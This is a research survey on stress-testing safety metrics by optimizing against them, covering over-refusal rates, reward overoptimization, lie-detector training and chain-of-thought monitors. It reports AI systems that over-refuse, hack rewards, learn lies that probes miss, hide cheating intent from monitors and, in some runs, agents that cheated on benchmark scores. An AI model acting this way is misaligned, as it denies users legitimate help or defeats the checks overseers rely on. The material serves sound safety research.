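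Combining the two rates can also hide which way a model errs. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents proceed with actions at work or hold back. On average, the models wrongly held back 28.1% of the time and wrongly proceeded 1.0% of the time. An agent that always proceeded would score 52.8%. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports the two rates separately, which is safer for a developer who cares more about one error than the other.

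Evidence conflicts on whether lowering attack success must raise refusals of harmless requests. Weidener and colleagues note that OR-Bench found a positive correlation between safety and over-refusal across 32 models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.10) across 72 models given paired instructions, although within the safest families, the more cautious versions refused harmless instructions more often. A trade-off within one model family therefore doesn't rule out improving both rates through better training.

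### From refusals to safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., August 2025) describes a change in what OpenAI rewards and illustrates the reason with an example. OpenAI's older model o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious one. Refusal training had taught it to judge the user's apparent intent, although the information would be just as dangerous either way.

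The newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the content of the reply. One reward model rates its safety from 0 to 1 under a written policy, another rates its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative. The ratings below are invented.

| Reply to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
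|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Fuller answer that slightly breaks the policy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Refusing everything now earns very little reward, and so does apologizing and then giving dangerous instructions, provided the grader recognizes the instructions as dangerous. But the last row shows that multiplying the scores lets extra helpfulness make up for a minor violation, whereas Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being helpful while strictly following the policy. A developer who wants a strict limit could give zero reward for any violation, but the grader's borderline decisions would then matter much more.

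Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method improved safety on requests with unclear intent and kept it similar on openly malicious ones, except for a small decline on those about crime. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy provided better evidence. They rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

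The remaining failures also seem milder. On prompts related to biological risks, an AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models differ in many other ways, so the safety training may explain only part of the gap.

GPT-5's policy still calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intent to do harm, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) argues for keeping the boundary between refusing and answering while making refusals more constructive. Measuring harm in the output comes closer to the property developers want, but it is much harder to grade, because the grader has to predict what someone could do with a reply. The reward is also computed from one prompt and one final reply at a time, so a person could collect harmless-looking pieces over several conversations and obtain something dangerous from replies that each scored well. The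 main comparison used ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so it didn't test the method against an attacker who kept adapting to it.

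## Stress-testing a metric by optimizing against it

Developers can test a metric's robustness as they would a model's, by attacking it. They optimize the metric in the ordinary way, but further than they ever plan to in practice. As they do, they track the property the metric is meant to measure, using a gold-standard measurement kept out of the optimization.

### The procedure

1. Choose a gold measurement. As far as possible, it should share no raters, training data or base model with the candidate metric.
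2. Write down the intended use, such as choosing the best of 16 answers or running 500 steps of reinforcement learning.
3. Optimize the candidate metric well past that point, saving the system at regular intervals from the start.
4. Score every saved system with both measurements, and plot both against the amount of optimization.
5. Find the peak of the gold curve, where the property stops improving and starts to fall.
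6. Repeat with other random seeds and other optimizers, and treat the earliest peak as the limit.

If the gold curve peaks before the level of optimization the developers intend to use, the metric fails. If it peaks later, the distance between that level and the peak is the safety margin. If it doesn't peak during the test, the developers know only that the limit lies beyond the range they tested.

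Early measurements matter because accuracy can start to fall almost at once. In *Better Call Reward*, the proxy reward for a legal reasoning model rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45 of a 476-step run. Over the same 30 steps, accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 cases, the finished model got 141 wrong that the original had got right, and only 4 right that the original had got wrong.

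### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind in 2022. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the gold measurement. They used this model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs written by a language model. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest to check the proxies' accuracy. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score as they did so.

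The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n selection: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Gold scores are scaled so that the original model scores zero and one unit is one standard deviation. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimizer, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means an earlier decline.

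For best-of-n selection, the slope of the gold curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α / (2β),

where the gold score is α²/(4β). The whole gain disappears at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1).

To use the first result, a developer has to convert n into d. For n = 1,000, the KL divergence is log 1,000 − 999/1,000, or about 5.9 nats, so d is about 2.43. The next table does this for an invented proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.2.

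| Answers compared | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.249 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.250 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

A developer who stopped at 1,000 answers would see the gain level off but not yet fall. At 60,000 answers, only 7% of the gain has been lost, and losing the rest would take about 200 billion answers. A metric that holds up under best-of-n selection may therefore still fail under reinforcement learning.

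Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning is less credible near the start of optimization, where it implies an infinitely steep slope. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

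Larger proxies held up better, and their constants changed smoothly with size. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The decline shows that the normal-error model, in which a higher score always means more of the property, can't fully explain the results. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to extremal failure, because optimization produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

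In a comparison of language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger model did not overoptimize more. It started with a better gold score and gained less, but both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is encouraging for developers who want to run the test on a small model first. However, the comparison covered only two sizes, and the researchers did not think either model was capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

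Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection looked far more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL divergence. However, reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

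Their formula also suggests how much developers could gain by retraining the proxy during optimization. Suppose they cover the distance d in k equal stages and collect fresh labels before each one. Adding up the stages gives

gold score = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k),

which is higher than before by βd × log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining, which the researchers did not test.

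### How often the gold curve turns

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated environments, such as a grid that an agent crosses to reach a goal. They varied the environment, the true reward and the proxy to get 30,400 data points. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of them. That figure depends on how they sampled the proxies, so it can't be applied to language models, but it shows that a fall is not inevitable.

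They also explain why the true reward can fall suddenly. The possible visit counts, which determine a policy's value, form a solid with flat faces. Optimization moves through the solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it hits a face, then continues along that face in a new direction. The true reward may rise until the direction changes and fall right after. The early part of the gold curve would then show no sign of the fall, so developers need to measure beyond the amount of optimization they intend to use instead of extrapolating to it.

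### Reward-model ensembles

If one reward model has exploitable errors, a developer can train several and combine their scores, a method called an ensemble. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of five models: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

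| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Exploits one model's error | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Exploits an error all five share | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The average prefers the second answer to the good one, and the two cautious rules do not. No rule catches the third.

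Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. When picking the best of up to 12,500 answers, they saw overoptimization with the plain average but not with either cautious rule. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

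Results on real human preferences were less favourable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. Ensembles that combined reward models from different pretraining runs did best. On a summarization task, outputs chosen with such an ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

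But reinforcement learning still found errors that all the members shared. An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

The choice of gold measurement affected how serious the problem looked. Eisenstein and colleagues first used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxy. They found more reward hacking when they switched to a separate language model that had not been trained on those data. A gold measurement trained on the same raters' judgments as the proxy can give high scores to the same mistakes.

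*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the optimized model approaches the one that developers would get by optimizing the average judgment of all such reward models. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of members, so quadrupling the ensemble roughly halves it. If the average judgment is wrong, the ensemble converges on that shared error.

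### A version without training

The same work offers a cheap first test. Developers sample answers from the original model and score each one with both the proxy and the gold measurement. If an optimizer perfectly maximizes the proxy with a KL penalty of weight λ, the expected gold score is

average of [gold × exp(proxy/λ)] / average of [exp(proxy/λ)],

with both averages taken over the original answers. A smaller λ means more optimization. Suppose 90% of answers score 0 on both measurements, 9% are good and score 1 on both, and 1% have a flaw that gives them a proxy score of 2 and a gold score of −1.

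| λ | Expected proxy score | Expected gold score |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | −0.70 |

The gold score rises and then falls even though no model has been trained. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough for a stable estimate of the reward gain, though small values of λ needed more.

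This test is useful for rejecting bad proxies, but it can't detect a flaw that is missing from the sample. In the example, a sample of 100 answers would have a 37% chance of containing no flawed ones. Training can also produce kinds of answer that the original model almost never writes. The formula describes a perfect optimizer. Best-of-n selection came close to this in the experiments, but three common training algorithms fell well short.

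### Whether benchmarks can replace the test

Most benchmarks for reward models measure accuracy, meaning how often the model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Accuracy does not necessarily predict how well a reward model withstands optimization.

Evidence is mixed on whether proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data. Gao and colleagues found weak support for this idea, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results point against it. On the summarization task, their 25 medium-sized reward models all had an accuracy of about 69%, with a standard deviation of less than one point. Yet pairs of models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from 16 answers more than half the time, and reinforcement learning made them disagree more.

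The answers in a reward model benchmark usually come from other models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to answers from the system being trained, so accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that accuracy does not necessarily reflect reliability, and proposes a benchmark based on the best-of-n curve, which is itself a short stress test.

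The benchmarks agree with one another. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared five evaluations across 17 reward models and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98. The evaluations evidently measure much the same thing, but their agreement doesn't show whether they measure resistance to optimization. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a better standard, which is that a benchmark should correlate with how well a model performs after developers train it with the reward model.

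In the tests by Gui and colleagues, accuracy predicted failures under best-of-n selection about as well as a measure designed to predict them. For now, a benchmark can help a developer discard weak reward models, but there is little evidence that it can show where the gold curve peaks.

### Selection on safety benchmarks at scale

An August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues used published safety benchmarks as optimization targets. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment had given agents a single score to raise, but the Chen study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, and measured most of them with several benchmarks.

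For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods for a small open model, trained it with each method for about 30 minutes, and shared the results. A method closed some share of the gap to a perfect result on each benchmark, and its score was the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks would score 40%, and one that left even one benchmark unimproved would score zero. This makes it hard to get a high score by exploiting a single benchmark.

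The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method scored higher than these people's ideas on all seven failures they addressed.

For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while 20% is the average of all six human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The humans also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the figures as a direct comparison.

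The checks outside the search are more informative. For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on it all ten times. They then used this hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the winner. For that they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and questions the tested model over several turns, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The winning methods improved the Petri score for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

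For two failures, the researchers ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Lower scores are safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

This is the study's closest equivalent to a gold curve. Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues offer three explanations: the benchmarks may provide no further useful signal, the small models may be near their limit, or the gains may continue too slowly to detect. Four methods for each failure are too few to tell which explanation is right. The results show no clear fall, but the researchers did not set out to push the search until the benchmarks broke.

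When agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, their gains stopped carrying over to some other benchmarks much sooner. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark they optimized and 69% on the one that the main study had kept hidden. But it closed only 2% of the gap on another benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a fourth. A developer who had used only the hidden benchmark as the gold measurement would have approved the method.

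In a larger trial on jailbreaks, three teams each optimized a different benchmark, and the winning methods showed almost no average change on tests their team had not used. The single benchmarks also rewarded excessive refusal. On StrongREJECT, methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests had closed 95% of the gap, while the methods they accepted had closed 43%.

The check on general ability was fairly coarse, disqualifying a method only if it lost more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The winners all got worse at following instructions, and five of the ten failures lost 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of the cheating methods became a reported winner.

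In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, close to the released model's 72%. But this time Sonnet 5 was optimizing for Petri itself, so the score can't also serve as an independent check.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all these measurements are proxies for behaviour in real use. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and their approach works only for failures that someone already knows how to measure.

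### What a pass proves

Failing a stress test is strong evidence against a metric, provided the gold measurement is sound. A pass supports only the claim that the gold measurement did not fall on the prompts tested, with the optimizer used and up to the amount of pressure applied.

The gold measurement is itself a proxy. Gao and colleagues' experiment measured how far the proxies departed from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, not how far that model departed from what people want. They cite an earlier robot hand that learned from human feedback to look, on camera, as if it was grasping a ball. If the gold measurement had relied on the same camera view, the proxy and gold scores would have risen together.

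Test data from an independent source is more useful than extra data from the same source. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had an agent generate training examples against sycophancy and set aside its most unusual categories for testing. The trained model failed 5.3% of the time on those categories. On an outside benchmark, its sycophancy score fell from 68% to 42%, a real improvement but still a far higher failure rate. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the first alone would have suggested that the problem was almost solved.

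A few runs without a decline are also weak evidence that the next run won't show one. If five independent seeds show no decline, the true chance of a decline in any given run could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Developers who keep revising the metric until it passes also need a new gold measurement, just as they would need a new attacker.

The test optimizer should be at least as strong as the one developers plan to use, and should run longer. A weak optimizer may miss an error that a stronger one would find within the same KL divergence. Developers therefore need to repeat the test when they change the training algorithm, the prompts or the model.

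## Interpretability scores and internal detectors as targets

The metrics considered so far mostly score what a system does. Two other kinds of metric use a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. An interpretability score rates how good an explanation of the network is. An internal detector estimates from the activations whether something is true of the system, for example that it is lying. A developer might optimize an interpretability score to get a network that people can understand, or a detector's output to get an honest one.

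### Scores for explanations of features

Many explanations start from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. There can be tens of thousands of features, so researchers have a language model explain them. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out the usual automated interpretability score:

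1. The language model reads examples that activate a feature and writes a description of it.
2. Using the description, it predicts which of a new set of passages activate the feature.
3. The score is the share of its predictions that are right.

Researchers still use this score as evidence for new designs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a version of it to individual neurons. Its sparse network scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary network of the same width and 0.5 for chance.

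*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on a network having learned anything. The researchers took open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the learned weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized networks. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, though the gap between them was clearer in the smallest models. When the researchers replaced each input word with fresh noise, scores fell to around chance.

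A random network can score well because it still passes on information about its input. For example, it can have a feature that activates only on the word "Tuesday", which is easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but the score does not measure this difference.

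A network's average interpretability score is a poor target. Suppose half of a network's features respond to single words and score 0.98, while the other half respond to abstract ideas and score 0.70. The average is 0.84. A developer could raise it to 0.98 by replacing every abstract feature with another single-word feature, but would lose the explanations that mattered most.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found a similar problem on real activations. It compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The random versions scored about as well as the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), predicting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

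Some scores pass this kind of check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations on two sets of images. One common score was nearly the same for all three, and another rated the untrained autoencoder above the trained ones. Scores based on matching features to human-labelled concepts dropped sharply without training, as they should. A developer should make this comparison before optimizing any interpretability score, although passing it doesn't show that the score would stay reliable under optimization.

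Heap and colleagues still consider the automated scores useful. A random network performs some simple computation, and an explanation of it can be correct, so a high score is not evidence that the explanation covers what the network learned.

### Scores for circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. To test a circuit's faithfulness, they disable the rest of the network and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The best-known example comes from GPT-2, an early language model, which completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The model gives every possible next word a score, and

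faithfulness = (circuit's lead for "Mary" over "John") / (full network's lead) × 100%.

The reported faithfulness of this circuit was 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method, disabling connections instead of whole components or substituting different values for the disabled activations. The version that best matched the original description of the circuit gave a median well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right answer more strongly than the full network did.

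Faithfulness even depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the full network's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's lead is 3 on the first and 2 on the second. If researchers average the leads before dividing, the faithfulness is 2.5/2.5, or 100%, although the circuit doesn't match the full network on either prompt. If they compute each prompt's percentage first, they get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The GPT-2 circuit also matched the full network much better on average than on many individual prompts.

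Algorithms that search for circuits by maximizing average faithfulness can exploit errors that cancel out across prompts. Reporting faithfulness on the worst prompts as well as the average would expose some of the circuits that score well this way.

### What a constitutive score would require

Researchers come closest to a constitutive score when they compile a short program directly into a network's weights, because they know which parts of the network implement it. Matching the known circuit can then be what makes an explanation correct.

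An answer key and the search algorithm scored against it must use the same definition of what counts as part of the circuit. One compiled network computed the proportion of characters so far that were "x". One of its connections carried only each character's position, which was the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changed nothing, but replacing it with zero destroyed information that the network needed. Three search algorithms seemed to fail because the answer key assumed replacement with zeros, while the algorithms used, or approximated, activations from other inputs. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders used the same kind of replacement for both, all three algorithms found the circuit perfectly.

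Nobody has the original program for an ordinary trained network. A stricter test could require an explanation to predict the network's output on every input in a stated set, and after every stated change to its components, but an exact copy of the network would pass without helping anyone understand it. Limiting the explanation's length would exclude the copy, but developers would still have to find out whether people can understand and use the explanations that remain. One possible gold measurement is how well people who have studied the explanation can predict the network's behaviour in new cases. None of the automated scores above measures this, so they are all indicators.

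### Training with a lie detector

Internal detectors raise a more urgent question because developers could use them to train models directly for honesty. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which multiplies a model's activations by learned weights, adds up the results, and flags a lie if the total exceeds a threshold.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when such a detector helps label training data. They created about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer denies the incident. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B.

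The procedure was as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using correct labels.
2. Run it on the remaining deceptive answers.
3. Assign a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie.
4. Use these rewards to generate preferences between the two answers, and train the model on the preferences.

The rewards represent raters who prefer a lie they don't notice, but reject it when the detector prompts a more careful review. By the formula that reward models use, such raters choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (The paper prints 5% for the second figure, which does not follow from its formula.)

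Cundy and Gleave compared two kinds of training. In on-policy training, the model writes its own answers and a reward model scores them. In off-policy training, the model learns only from the fixed pairs. The table shows three of the resulting models.

| Training | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
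| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

With on-policy training, the share of lies rose above 85% once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70–75% of lies. With off-policy training, it stayed under 25% at realistic detector accuracy. A strong KL penalty, which kept the model close to an honest starting model, also helped. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying down towards zero, while with a weak one the model told undetected lies about 90% of the time.

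### Why undetected lies still pay

If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, the expected reward for lying is

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

The truth earns a reward of 1, so lying has a higher expected reward only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. The detector in the experiment caught 57%, well above that threshold, but still failed because a detector's errors aren't random. Training can favour whichever lies the detector misses, and each of those earns 2.

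On-policy training makes it easier for the model to find lies that the detector misses. Suppose the model tries eight different lies in answer to a question, and the detector has the same independent chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one escapes is 94% if the detector catches 70% of lies, 57% if it catches 90%, and 8% if it catches 99%. A more accurate detector makes the model less likely to find an undetected lie, but the highest-scoring policy still tells one whenever one is available. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their method leaves this incentive in place.

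A KL penalty does change the objective. If training perfectly maximizes the average reward with a KL penalty of weight β, then

odds of an undetected lie over the truth = starting odds × exp(1/β).

The 1 in the formula is the difference between the two rewards. The table starts from odds of one undetected lie to 1,000 truthful answers.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Undetected lies after training |
|---|---|---|
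| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

A penalty therefore protects honesty only if it is strong enough for the reward at stake and the starting model rarely tells such lies. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could use a strong enough penalty, because recent methods for training reasoning models use ever weaker ones.

Some of the honesty also came from a weakness in the reward model. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the training data contained few undetected lies, and the reward model seems not to have learned to score them highly. With a stronger reward model, lying generally increased at the same detector accuracy. Better reward models could therefore make this method less safe.

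The off-policy result also has a less encouraging explanation. The share of lies rose gradually as raters preferred more of the lies in the data, so the model may have copied the mixture it was trained on. Off-policy training limited the search for undetected lies, but it didn't make truthful answers score highest.

### Detector accuracy before and during training

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies in the situations where developers will use it. Current detectors' ability to do this depends heavily on the kind of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognize lies the models had told in 12 settings. AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random truthful answer, reached 0.95 on kinds of lie used in training but only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds.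 The labels were also uncertain, since a more careful check changed about a quarter of them.

A broader detector did much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources to detect knowing falsehoods (statements a model believes are false). On two tests of AI agents secretly pursuing a second task, the probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly better than the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. In another test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and only one was lying. A probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones.

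These results make accurate detection look achievable, but nobody trained those agents against the probes. A model optimized to avoid saying things it knows are false could still mislead people with true statements, a behavior that Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude from their definition.

A detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalized a small model whenever a probe or an AI judge flagged reward hacking. Most runs still learned to hack. Simulated monitors that made mistakes at random worked as well as the real ones or better, even when they were less accurate, because their mistakes had no pattern to exploit. This result supports the calculation above, in which a fairly low detection rate removes the incentive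 to lie if the errors are random.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) reports a more hopeful result. The study trained models to lower the scores of probes for harmfulness or dishonesty. The models soon satisfied fixed harmfulness probes completely but continued to help with harmful requests. Harmful behaviour fell substantially when the researchers kept updating the probes during training. A separate model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 on 100 questions from MASK, which compares answers given under pressure with neutral ones.

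New probes could still detect both properties afterwards. For dishonesty, their AUROC was 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. This is good evidence that training on probes need not remove the information that detectors use. But the main check used labelled answers like those used to train the probes, and catching the trained model's own remaining lies could be harder. In the harmlessness results, many of the safer replies were garbled or avoided the request instead of refusing it.

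### The dispute over training on internals

Some critics would never train on these measurements. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes, argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and use any technique that reveals how the model produced that output only to check the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gave the reason in 2022: penalizing detectable bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. If the second effect is stronger, developers don't get the safety they wanted and can no longer tell that it is missing.

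In *It Is Reasonable To Research…* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects a general ban on training against proxies based on activations. All training optimizes some proxy, and Nanda sees no principle that permits proxies based on outputs but rules out those based on activations, so experiments have to settle the matter. Activations might also reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it expected a test.

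Nanda adds that a detector doesn't have to be impossible to fool. If a model can satisfy it either by behaving well or by evading it, training tends to find whichever is easier, so evasion only has to be harder than good behaviour. This is plausible, but it requires good behaviour to be easy to learn. Good behaviour was easy to learn in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, yet on-policy training still produced lies when the detector was weak, because those lies earned more reward.

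The researcher Bronson Schoen replied that the crucial requirement is a held-out detector, one that training has not compromised. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, but one who trains on activations and sees the bad behaviour disappear has no deeper level to check, and may have taught the model to hide it. Schoen also worried that companies tend to use a helpful method until someone shows that it causes concealment, when they should first have to show that it doesn't.

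Nanda answered that "internals" covers many techniques, and a model that defeats one kind of probe may not defeat another. That is a fair objection to treating interpretability as a single test that training either preserves or destroys. But Wong and colleagues found that when training made one AI judge less accurate, three judges not used in training lost roughly three quarters as much accuracy as that judge did. A detector held out of training can therefore still fail along with the one developers trained on. Developers need to measure whether the two fail together, as they would for a gold measurement in a stress test.

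The September 2026 results complicate Nanda's position too. Nanda expected that repeatedly updating probes would improve training but eventually produce models that no probe could read, and was less worried about fixed probes. In the experiments, fixed probes failed, while updated ones worked without making the properties unreadable. The study does not settle whether this would hold under stronger optimization, which was Nanda's main concern.

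Some researchers already use internal detectors as training targets, though the practice is disputed. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes on a model's internal features to reward factually correct claims. A held-out check is less necessary there than when probes are used to detect a model's hidden aims, because people can look up many of the claims.

### Rewards for written reasoning

The same dispute applies to reasoning that models write before they answer. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it. Josh Levy, a commenter on that work, pointed out that the monitor had access to the model's reasoning but not its actions. Monitoring both might have made honest work the easier option.

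An Anthropic experiment gives this idea some support. Researchers trained a model to get harmful code past monitors. Reasoning helped the model evade a monitor of its output or a monitor of its reasoning, but not both together. This single result doesn't show that a stronger model would also fail.

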